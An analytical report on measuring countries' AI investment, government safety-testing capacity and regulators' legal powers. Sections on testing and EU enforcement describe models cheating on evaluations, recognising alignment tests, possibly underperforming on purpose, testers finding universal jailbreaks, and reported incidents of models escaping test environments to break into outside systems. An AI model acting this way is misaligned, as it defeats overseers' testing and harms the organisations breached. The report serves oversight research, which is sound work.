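Companies pay for most of the chips and researchers behind frontier models, so their spending should be a good guide to a country's capacity to develop AI. Newspapers usually quote private AI investment, which Stanford HAI put at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to 1. This figure covers only one kind of spending, and the gap between countries changes a great deal when other kinds are included.

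### What the usual series counts

The series comes from the data company Quid. It adds up private financing, such as venture capital and private equity rounds, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. "AI company" is a broad label. About 42% of the $344.7 billion raised worldwide in 2025 went to a category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, and the rest went to fields such as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity.

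Private investment appears to count towards the country of the company that receives it, wherever the investors are. Japan's SoftBank led a $40 billion round for OpenAI in 2025, yet Japan's total for the year is $1.1 billion.

A few very large rounds make up much of the totals. Only 28 of the 5,505 financing events in 2025 exceeded $1 billion. Anthropic's $13 billion round that September was larger than China's total for the whole year. If the series includes that round and OpenAI's in full, removing both would lower the American total to $232.9 billion and its ratio to China's total from 23 to about 19.

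### Spending that never passes through a funding round

Microsoft and Google can fund data centres from profits or borrowing, without venture capital. The private investment series therefore doesn't count the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in fiscal 2025. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital spending in 2025 at more than $150 billion. That looks too high, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that autumn to expect $91–93 billion. Alphabet's figure covers more than AI, but it is still about seven times China's private AI investment.

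Leaving out companies' capital spending also understates investment in the countries where American companies build. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, more than four times India's private AI investment that year ($4.1 billion). It would therefore also be wrong to credit all of a company's capital spending to its home country.

Private investment figures also leave out large companies' research budgets. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) compares these budgets using the 2,000 companies worldwide that spend the most on research. American companies spend the largest share of their sales on research in both computer hardware and software. European companies are slightly behind in hardware and far behind in software. Chinese companies spend a larger share on hardware research than they did a decade ago but a smaller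 share on software research.

A fall in research spending as a share of sales may only mean that sales grew faster than research budgets. The published figures also cover all research, because companies rarely report AI spending separately.

The series also excludes loans and computing contracts. OpenAI's five-year contract with the cloud company Oracle, signed in September 2025, is worth $300 billion, more than all the private AI investment recorded in the United States that year. Investors had separately valued OpenAI at $300 billion that March, but OpenAI did not receive either sum.

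Stanford HAI also publishes a wider total for "corporate investment", which adds takeovers, minority stakes and share offerings. This total reached $581.7 billion in 2025. Some deals don't fit even these wider categories. For example, Google hired key staff from the start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license its technology, which had much the same effect as buying part of the company.

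Adding all the missing items to the series would count many dollars twice. Investors give money to OpenAI, which spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, much of it on rented cloud capacity. The cloud companies then use that income to buy more chips.

### China's guidance funds

China's private investment figure leaves out much of what its government invests. National and local governments set up guidance funds to earn a return while building up favoured industries. Stanford HAI notes that these funds invested an estimated $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Private figures alone therefore probably understate China's spending, according to Stanford HAI.

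Published totals for China's government investment funds may include money that has not been spent. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of shareholding. It describes $912 billion in one place as the amount the funds invested over a decade and in another as their total capital, some of which may be unspent. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives a similar total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) and describes it as committed capital, which investors have promised but not necessarily paid in.

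The AI share is uncertain too. Beraja and colleagues put it at 23%, or about $210 billion. They identify AI companies from China's official business register, which lists 1.4 million of them. Quid, by contrast, counts 1,766 newly funded Chinese AI companies since 2013. Many of those 1.4 million probably have only a loose connection to AI.

Even so, the funds are large enough to change the comparison. Spread over ten years, $184 billion is $18.4 billion a year. Adding that to China's 2025 figure would bring it to $30.8 billion and reduce the American lead from 23:1 to about 9:1.

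That sum probably counts some money twice. About 73% of the government money passes through intermediate funds, some of them private. A start-up that receives government money through a private fund may appear in Quid's data as privately financed. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. Much of the Chinese investment recorded as private may therefore be state money.

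Announcements of new funds need the same care as announcements of government budgets. Stanford HAI lists a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies, announced in March 2025. Wang describes what appears to be the same fund as having 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) and being meant to attract a trillion yuan ($140 billion) from regional and private investors over its lifetime. Haag puts that lifetime at 20 years, so even if the fund meets its target, it would average about $7 billion a year.

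Some of the money also goes to computing capacity that nobody uses. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were idle.

### How the OECD reaches €257 billion

The OECD and the European Commission published a very different kind of estimate in September 2025. Instead of starting with a list of AI companies, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, start with everything a country spends on ten broad items, such as software, research and the pay of computing specialists. They multiply each total by an estimate of AI's share:

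$$\text{AI investment} = \sum_i \text{total spending}_i \times \text{AI share}_i$$

The shares come from patents, scientific publications, university courses and workforce estimates. The result for the European Union in 2023 is €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion.

French spending on software and databases shows how one line is calculated. The paper also tests an alternative set of AI shares that relies less on patents. The total in the first row is the published result divided by the published share.

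| France, software and databases, 2023 | Main estimate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending (calculated) | €91.2 billion | €91.2 billion |
| AI patents as a share of computing and telecoms patents | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| AI specialists as a share of computing specialists | Not used | 9.3% |
| AI share applied | 20.7% | 15.0% (the average) |
| Estimated AI investment | €18.9 billion | €13.7 billion |

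Changing the proxy for AI's share of spending lowers France's total by €5.2 billion, even though French companies' purchases are the same. The main estimate assumes that AI's share of companies' software spending equals the ratio of AI patents to computing patents. That may be reasonable for a large economy, but it produces badly wrong results for some small ones. Lithuania's AI share is 133% because the paper identifies the two kinds of patent separately and counts more AI patents than computing patents. Its estimated AI spending on software (€1.74 billion) is therefore larger than all its software spending (about €1.30 billion). Romania had no AI patents, so the main estimate puts its AI spending on software at zero, compared with €1.36 billion in the alternative estimate.

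Pay for computing specialists is the largest item in the EU total, at 39%. There is no direct count of AI specialists in each country, so Fonteneau and colleagues estimate their numbers from places on university courses with AI content. This gives the implausible result that 57% of Romania's computing specialists work on AI, compared with 9% of France's.

About 73% of the €257 billion is classed as private, but spending is classified by industry, not by who owns the organisation. Public administration, education and health count as public and all other industries count as private, so a private hospital's software counts as public investment.

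The same method, using the published private shares, puts business spending on AI research in 2023 at about €66 billion in the United States, €28 billion in the EU and €2.8 billion in Britain. *Measuring AI investment*, the OECD's online summary, puts Britain's total public and private spending on AI research at about €10 billion, but the paper's own table gives €5.0 billion.

### Why two reasonable totals differ more than tenfold

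The funding-round series gives a total of roughly $50 billion for all EU countries from 2013 to 2024, according to Haag. The OECD method gives €188 billion of private AI investment in the EU in 2023 alone. At about $1.08 to the euro, that is $203 billion, almost 50 times the yearly average in the funding-round series.

A hypothetical German insurer shows why the funding-round series and the OECD estimate differ. It pays its computing staff €100 million a year and spends €50 million on software. It adds nothing to the funding-round series because it has never raised money as an AI company. It adds about €35 million to the OECD estimate, which applies Germany's AI shares of 24.3% for pay and 20.5% for software whether or not the insurer uses any AI. A start-up that raised €35 million to train a model would add that full amount to the funding-round series.

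AI investment can reasonably be defined in two ways. Funding rounds show how much new money specialist companies have received, while the OECD method is meant to measure what the whole economy spends on developing and adopting AI. Only the money from funding rounds is likely to pay for a frontier model.

Even two broad definitions can produce different estimates. An earlier European Commission report, which Dalla Benetta co-wrote, also included skills, data, design and the way companies are organised, but put EU AI investment in 2020 at €12.7–16 billion. Even at 51% annual growth, the highest rate given in the report's summary, €16 billion would have reached only €55 billion by 2023.

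Whether the EU has met its target of investing €20 billion a year in AI by 2030 depends on the estimation method. By the earlier estimate, it was still short of the target in 2020. OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* describes the target as "largely met" in 2023, although €257 billion is almost 13 times the target.

The definition also changes the apparent size of the American lead. The table divides the American total by each of the others. The second column uses OECD venture capital data that Haag reproduces, and the third covers only research, software, hardware and telecoms equipment.

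| American total divided by that of (calculated) | Funding rounds, Quid, 2013–24 | Venture capital, OECD data, 2012–24 | OECD and Commission method, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9.4 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Britain | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Canada | 31 | 30 | 13 |
| China | 3.9 | 2.2 | No estimate |

The American lead over Europe is much smaller in the last column because ordinary European businesses buy a lot of software. The first two columns measure nearly the same thing and have similar figures for Europe, Britain and Canada, but the OECD's venture total for China is more than twice Quid's ($276 billion against $119 billion). China's investment total is therefore the least certain of the four, even without counting guidance funds.

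### A London laboratory with an American owner

Whether Google DeepMind's work counts as British depends on the measure. The company, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Its owner is Alphabet, in California, because Google bought the original company, DeepMind, in 2014.

Google funds its London laboratory from its own income, so this spending is not part of Britain's $5.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025. Rankings of company research budgets normally assign all of a company's spending to the parent's home country, in this case the United States. Surveys of where research takes place count the laboratory's work in London as British research with foreign funding. National accounts treat research as an investment by whoever owns the results, so work a British subsidiary does for its American parent can appear as a British export.

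Counts of AI models by country seem to go by where the developer's owner is based. London-based Google DeepMind released several important models in 2025, yet Stanford HAI credited Britain with only one notable model that year.

A change in financing could greatly increase Britain's private AI investment figure even if no researchers moved. If Alphabet made Google DeepMind a separate British company and outside investors put in $20 billion, the figure would rise from $5.9 billion to $25.9 billion.

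Google DeepMind's location in London still matters because its researchers can leave to start British companies, and the British government can apply its laws to the laboratory's offices and staff. But Alphabet sets the laboratory's budget and could move projects to California. A forecaster should ignore Google DeepMind when asking whether a British-owned company will release a frontier model, but the laboratory is probably the most important evidence on whether researchers in Britain will help to build one.

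### What investment shows in advance

Large computing contracts can reveal plans years before any chips are running. OpenAI's contract with Oracle begins in 2027 and covers 4.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centres used 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the contract would power about 4.1 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025. More efficient chips would raise the number.

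But contracted spending is still only planned. This contract averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 was running at about $25 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI. The company can pay only if its revenue grows very quickly or lenders and investors keep funding it. Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI announced with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX in January 2025, planned to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

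Very large funding rounds are also useful early evidence that a company can keep training frontier models. Anthropic's $13 billion round, for example, was nearly twice the $6.8 billion it spent on computing in 2025. The thousands of smaller rounds are much weaker evidence about the frontier, and a rise in a country's total funding may come entirely from medical software or robotics.

The lack of a large funding round is weaker evidence than the presence of one. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder as DeepSeek, funded the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, so a forecaster watching venture capital would have missed it. A large lead in investment also doesn't guarantee a similar lead in results. By March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Stanford HAI's measure.

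Investment figures mainly show how much AI activity a government has to oversee. A regulator can use large funding rounds and computing contracts to decide which companies to watch, and rapid growth in both is a sign that its workload will grow too. But neither shows whether the state inspects frontier developers, has people who can test their models, or has laws that can delay a release.

Even state investment is weak evidence that a government can oversee AI companies, though owning part of a company could help it do so. According to Beraja and colleagues, a government agency usually manages each of China's guidance funds and can veto its investments. But that veto doesn't let the agency stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and most of the money reaches companies through other funds. Ownership can also make officials less willing to intervene. Wang describes local officials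 who change posts every three to five years and prefer investments that show measurable progress before their next review. Such officials have little reason to delay a promising product for a safety test.

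## Government capacity to test AI models

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test or study companies' advanced models to find out what they can do. A well-funded institute can still fail if it lacks something essential, such as access to the model, though people usually compare institutes by budget.

The table follows an imaginary test of whether a new model can break into a company's network.

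| Step | What happens | Public measure |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The developer lets officials use the model before release | Access agreements |
| Building tasks | Engineers build a mock company network with hidden flaws | Technical staff |
| Running them | The model attacks the network hundreds of times, with different tools | Compute, days allowed |
| Judging the result | Staff read the logs to see how the model got in, or why it failed | Models tested before release |
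| Reporting | Officials inform the developer, ministers and perhaps the public | Reports published |
| Acting | The developer repairs or delays the model | Releases changed or delayed |

### Getting access to a model

The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sits within the Commerce Department. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to the personal website hey.paris. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

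The number of agreements is a crude measure because some kinds of access are much more useful than others. Under the 2026 agreements, developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This access is useful because when a model only refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers can't tell whether it could.

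Testers who have only the public version of a model must first get around its safeguards, and this is taking longer. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time Britain's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and a later one. Better safeguards protect the public, but they also take time from testers who lack special access.

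Officials need no agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release on 16 June 2026, which was too late to keep other people from downloading it.

A good reputation may also help testers get access. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with Britain's institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, but if the pattern holds more widely, a government that starts with a weak team could find it hard to catch up.

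### Building and running the tests

Much of the work of testing an AI model comes before the model arrives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a fully equipped American centre would need $24.6 million a year to develop tests and standards, and another $13.7 million to run the tests and follow AI developments around the world. IFP expects staff to move from building tests to running them, because a finished test may not need a major update for many years.

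In the British institute's tests, models' success rate on cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to hey.paris. If scores keep rising at that pace, models will soon pass nearly every task, and the tests will no longer show which model is more dangerous. Engineers would have to keep building harder tests.

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people and leave almost nothing for compute. A House bill to establish the American centre in law would also cap its number of "critical technical experts", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment. With the cap in place, a larger budget would not let the centre hire more of these experts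 than the cap allows.

A count of the centre's own staff would miss people in other parts of government who help with its work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group of experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. IFP expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with such departments, so it may have to hire fewer specialists.

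Testing a model well takes many attempts because its performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Testers have to try different setups to find out what the model can do at its best. A team with only three days might conclude that a model can't break into a mock network, even though three weeks of testing would have revealed a setup in which it can. The number of days testers get before a model's release would be one of the most useful measures of oversight capacity, but neither Britain nor the United States publishes it regularly.

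Testing needs far less compute than development. IFP budgets compute at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million in an $84 million budget. OpenAI spent about that much on computing every three hours in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. The institute can't spend that sum itself, and the figure doesn't show how many hours of computing its testers get.

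### Judging whether a result is real

A model may fail a test because a question is faulty, or pass by trying every possible answer. According to IFP, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out what happened. Models can also cheat, for example by finding an answer file that the testers left on the machine. The American centre's research blog has an article on cheating by AI agents.

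Test results are harder to judge when the model suspects it is being tested. This matters most for alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended when it has a chance to misbehave. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

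Suppose testers put such a model through 1,000 scenarios and it behaves well in all of them. In 960, it has considered that it might be in a test, which leaves 40 in which it hasn't. The highest rate of misbehaviour *p* that is compatible with *n* good results, at 95% confidence, comes from this equation:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

*p* is 0.3% for 1,000 scenarios and 7.2%, or about one case in 14, for 40. If only the 40 scenarios counted, a result that seemed to rule out all but very rare misbehaviour would be much less reassuring.

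Discarding the other 960 is probably too pessimistic. A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and even a model that is sure may behave as it normally would. If it suspects a test just as often in real use, its behaviour in the laboratory could still indicate how it behaves there. But some of the 40 may be unreliable too, because a model might recognise a test without saying so in writing. Testers could learn more by comparing the model's suspicions and behaviour in tests with those in real use, but developers hold most of the records needed for this.

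Tests of what a model can do are less vulnerable to the model recognising that it is being tested, because the result is still valid if the model tries its best. However, a model that deliberately did badly could seem safer than it is.

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight works now and how it could get worse. If tests become less informative, a government could double its staff and test twice as many models without learning more about how they will behave.

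### Publishing results and acting on them

Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. CAISI didn't necessarily test more models, because it may have evaluated the same one several times. Neither figure shows how many tests took place before release, when developers can fix faults before they reach the public.

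The number of publications is an even weaker measure of testing. Only one of five consecutive entries on the AI Security Institute's blog in May and June 2026 was a test of models, and it tested whether AI systems admit to being AI. The others were a report on oversight, an agreement with Australia, a joint statement with Germany, and a release of engineering tools.

The American centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, according to veda.ng, another personal website. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre may have kept testing and given its results to officials privately. If so, a forecaster who used published reports to measure testing could wrongly conclude that it had stopped. Even then, outside experts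 couldn't check the unpublished results.

It is also hard to tell what governments do with the results. According to veda.ng, no institute had forced a Western developer to delay a frontier model by August 2026. Developers sometimes make changes voluntarily, but these are difficult to trace to a government test. For example, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold while British testers were helping companies improve their safeguards, but the companies were also making improvements themselves, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. A list of faults that testers reported, with the date the developer fixed each one, would be better evidence.

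### Eight national institutes

Britain publishes the most complete figures. Its technology department, DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million to the institute for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to maintain current operations. If prices rise 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of 16% from the 2025/26 budget.

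The extra £120 million that the government announced in October 2026 would reverse most of this cut. If the institute received it on top of the planned £60 million a year and spent it evenly over three years, its budget would be £100 million a year, slightly less than the £106 million implied by the 2025/26 figure.

Figures for other countries are less complete. The US figure comes from the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The figures for Japan and India come from veda.ng's August 2026 comparison and are less reliable. A dash means the source gives no figure.

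| Country | Money | Staff | Official basis and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned | More than 100 technical | Department's research plans, October 2025 | DSIT; AI Security Institute |
| United States | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | – | Statement on the spending law, January 2026 | Federal Budget IQ |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | – | Federal budget, 2024 | Centre for Future Generations |
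| Japan | – | About 23 | None given | veda.ng |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the institute's host centre | – | Government grant, 2022 | Centre for Future Generations |
| South Korea | – | – | None specific to the institute | veda.ng |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, period unstated | – | Ministerial announcement, November 2025 | hey.paris |
| India | ₹204.6 million for a wider safety programme | – | Parliamentary record, undated | veda.ng |

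These sums aren't comparable enough to rank. Britain's is a yearly budget, the American figure is a maximum, and Canada's is a five-year pledge. India's figure, roughly $2 million, is the ceiling for the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of its national AI programme, so the institute may receive only some of it. South Korea's national AI budget for 2026 is ₩10.1 trillion, but it mainly funds industrial policy. Counting it as safety funding would make South Korea's institute look far better funded than Britain's.

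An institute with a low or missing budget figure may still be active. Singapore's institute had tried to find faults in a frontier model by 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Australia's institute signed an agreement with Britain's in May 2026 to share research findings and good testing practice. Like most countries, Australia has no frontier developer, and hey.paris questions whether the Australian institute will get to test models before they go on sale worldwide. British results could partly make up for a lack of early access, but only while Britain keeps testing models and sharing what it finds.

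### The American centre's remit and money

The American centre opened in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, with an initial $10 million for 2024–25. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Its remit also changed, and it now focuses on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to NIST, it also assesses adversaries' models and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Britain's research list also includes whether models behave as intended and how people could control one that didn't. The two bodies could therefore run the same number of tests but look for different dangers.

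The centre's appropriation has barely changed since it opened, although several larger figures are in circulation.

| Amount a year | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Law |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan | IFP's estimate of current funds |
| $20 million | House bill covering fiscal 2027–32 | Approved by committee in June 2026 |
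| $26 million | Cost of a limited centre | IFP estimate |
| $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Proposal |
| $84 million | Cost of a fully equipped centre | IFP estimate |
| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill | Withdrawn |

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, but the centre's $10 million is a maximum. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a group of House members, describes $10 million as "allocated" to the centre without mentioning that it is a maximum. The House bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

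The budget for fiscal 2027 remains unsettled. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has told Congress that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). The Senate's draft bills came out on 12 November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for the centre. Temporary funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

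IFP calculated its $84 million figure by estimating the staff needed for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre. It added 10% for overheads, then a further 10% of that total for contractors and 8% for compute. At $350,000 per person, this implies a staff of about 185 ($84 million ÷ 1.18 ÷ 1.10 ÷ $350,000). The limited version would have about 57 people and could run core tests for weapons risks, cyberattacks and hidden backdoors, but would have little capacity to work with industry and other governments.

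IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its testing body received the same share of government spending as Britain's. That seems too high, because federal spending is about $7 trillion a year and British public spending about $1.8 trillion, so the same share as Britain's £66 million would be about $350 million. Both figures are based on the assumption that testing costs grow with the size of the government. IFP's estimate of the cost of each task is a better guide to what the centre needs.

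Changes of leadership can weaken a testing body without changing its budget. In April 2026 the centre's new director lasted only days, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director, according to ABC News. In October, the White House was planning to bring in three senior officials from the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If $15 million pays for at most 42 people, those three are at least 7% of the staff. Critics fear that the centre's findings will become political, while others expect the centre to gain influence and money from the move.

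### Who could use Claude Mythos

A government's budget can hide gaps in its access to AI models, as IFP's account of Claude Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, illustrates. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than previous models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. After their release in 2026, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Only some federal agencies could use Mythos. CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure such as power grids, still had no access weeks after the model's release.

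CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, already had experts in the TRAINS taskforce, but this formal link between departments hadn't been enough to get CISA access to Mythos. According to veda.ng, Britain's institute had examined Mythos before its release, so it had used the model before CISA, the American agency that would have to help defend against it.

IFP uses this episode to argue for a larger budget, but it supports better coordination at least as strongly. An $84 million centre could have briefed other agencies sooner and more fully, but the extra money wouldn't have given CISA a right to use Mythos. IFP doesn't explain what kept CISA from getting access. In October, a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason to move the centre's leaders, according to Reuters.

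A more informative measure would record which agencies can use each frontier model and how many days after release they got access. For Mythos, CISA's figure would be at least 14 days, a delay that the testing centre's budget would not show.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the outsiders with the deepest access to AI developers don't work for governments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

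Independent evaluators could add to a country's oversight capacity if its government can use their findings. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A regulator preparing for future models would want this estimate, but a government with few technical staff might struggle to produce it.

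Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. Officials who relied on the published report couldn't see that evidence, though METR's staff had.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for regulators, which can demand records and order a bank to change its practices. METR, a nonprofit, can do neither, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Nonprofits also can't replace government specialists for tests that require classified information about weapons.

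It is also unclear which country should get credit for these evaluators. METR is based in California and Apollo Research began in London, yet both assess OpenAI. Counting Apollo as British capacity would credit Britain with access that its government doesn't control. A tally of agreements would count METR twice, although it is one organisation with limited staff.

Outside evaluators may become more important if governments leave safety largely to companies. According to ABC News, President Trump asked leading developers in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration hasn't said how it will check what they do. Analysts should list outside evaluators separately and count them toward a country's oversight capacity only when a law or contract entitles the government to their full findings.

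## Legal powers and administrative capacity

When government testers find a dangerous fault in a model, they can ask the developer to fix it. If the developer refuses, the outcome depends on what the law lets officials do and whether the government has enough people to do it. The most important powers are to demand information, inspect a company or its model, delay a release, fine the developer, and order it to withdraw a model already in use.

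### Six governments compared

The EU row below draws on *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), and the other rows summarise the laws themselves. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and Britain relies on its existing regulators. The rows for these two countries therefore show the nearest general powers.

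| Government | Demand information | Inspect | Delay or withdraw a model | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Yes | Can test the model and see its source code | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 2 August 2026 |
| United States, federal | Through consumer-protection law | By agreement | No general power | None specific to AI models | – |
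| California (SB 53) | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No | No | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| Britain | Through data-protection law, for example | Models by agreement | No power specific to AI models | 4% of turnover, or £17.5 million if higher, under data-protection law | May 2018 |
| China (generative AI rules) | Yes | Yes | Chatbots for the public need a security assessment first; regulators can suspend them | Set by other laws | 15 August 2023 |
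| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Yes | Yes, including premises | Can order a company to stop or correct a violation | ₩30 million | 22 January 2026 |

Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for refusing the EU information or access. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these refusals.

The American row would have looked different in 2024, when an executive order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 two senators proposed an AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. This proposal is a bill, so it should not be included in a table of legal powers.

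The fines differ enormously. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in early 2026, so a fine of 3% of revenue would be $750 million, as much as the company spent on computing every 17 days in 2025. California's $1 million fine would cover about half an hour of that computing, and South Korea's ₩30 million fine (about $20,000) would cover less than a minute.

The laws also cover different models. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and South Korea's safety duties start at the same level. The EU presumes that models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more pose "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so several frontier models probably meet the EU's threshold but not the other two.

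There is little public evidence that governments outside Europe have used these powers on frontier models. China's internet regulator said in June 2025 that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign aimed largely at unregistered services and illegal content. The campaign shows that the regulator can remove products quickly, but not that it can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. South Korea has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first annual summary is due in 2027. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Britain's data-protection regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap over its chatbot in 2023 and closed the case the next year, after Snap improved its risk assessment.

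### The EU's first four months

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Developers had to follow those rules from August 2025, but the office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Two incidents that summer gave it an early test. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in late July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

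The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills gives the date as 1 September, but Mätzler's firm represents model developers before the office and is the better source. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin reports that the office judged those documents insufficient and used its formal powers.

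*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

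The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, suggests an AI fine could take years. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, four months after the law's duties began to apply, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, an AI case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028.

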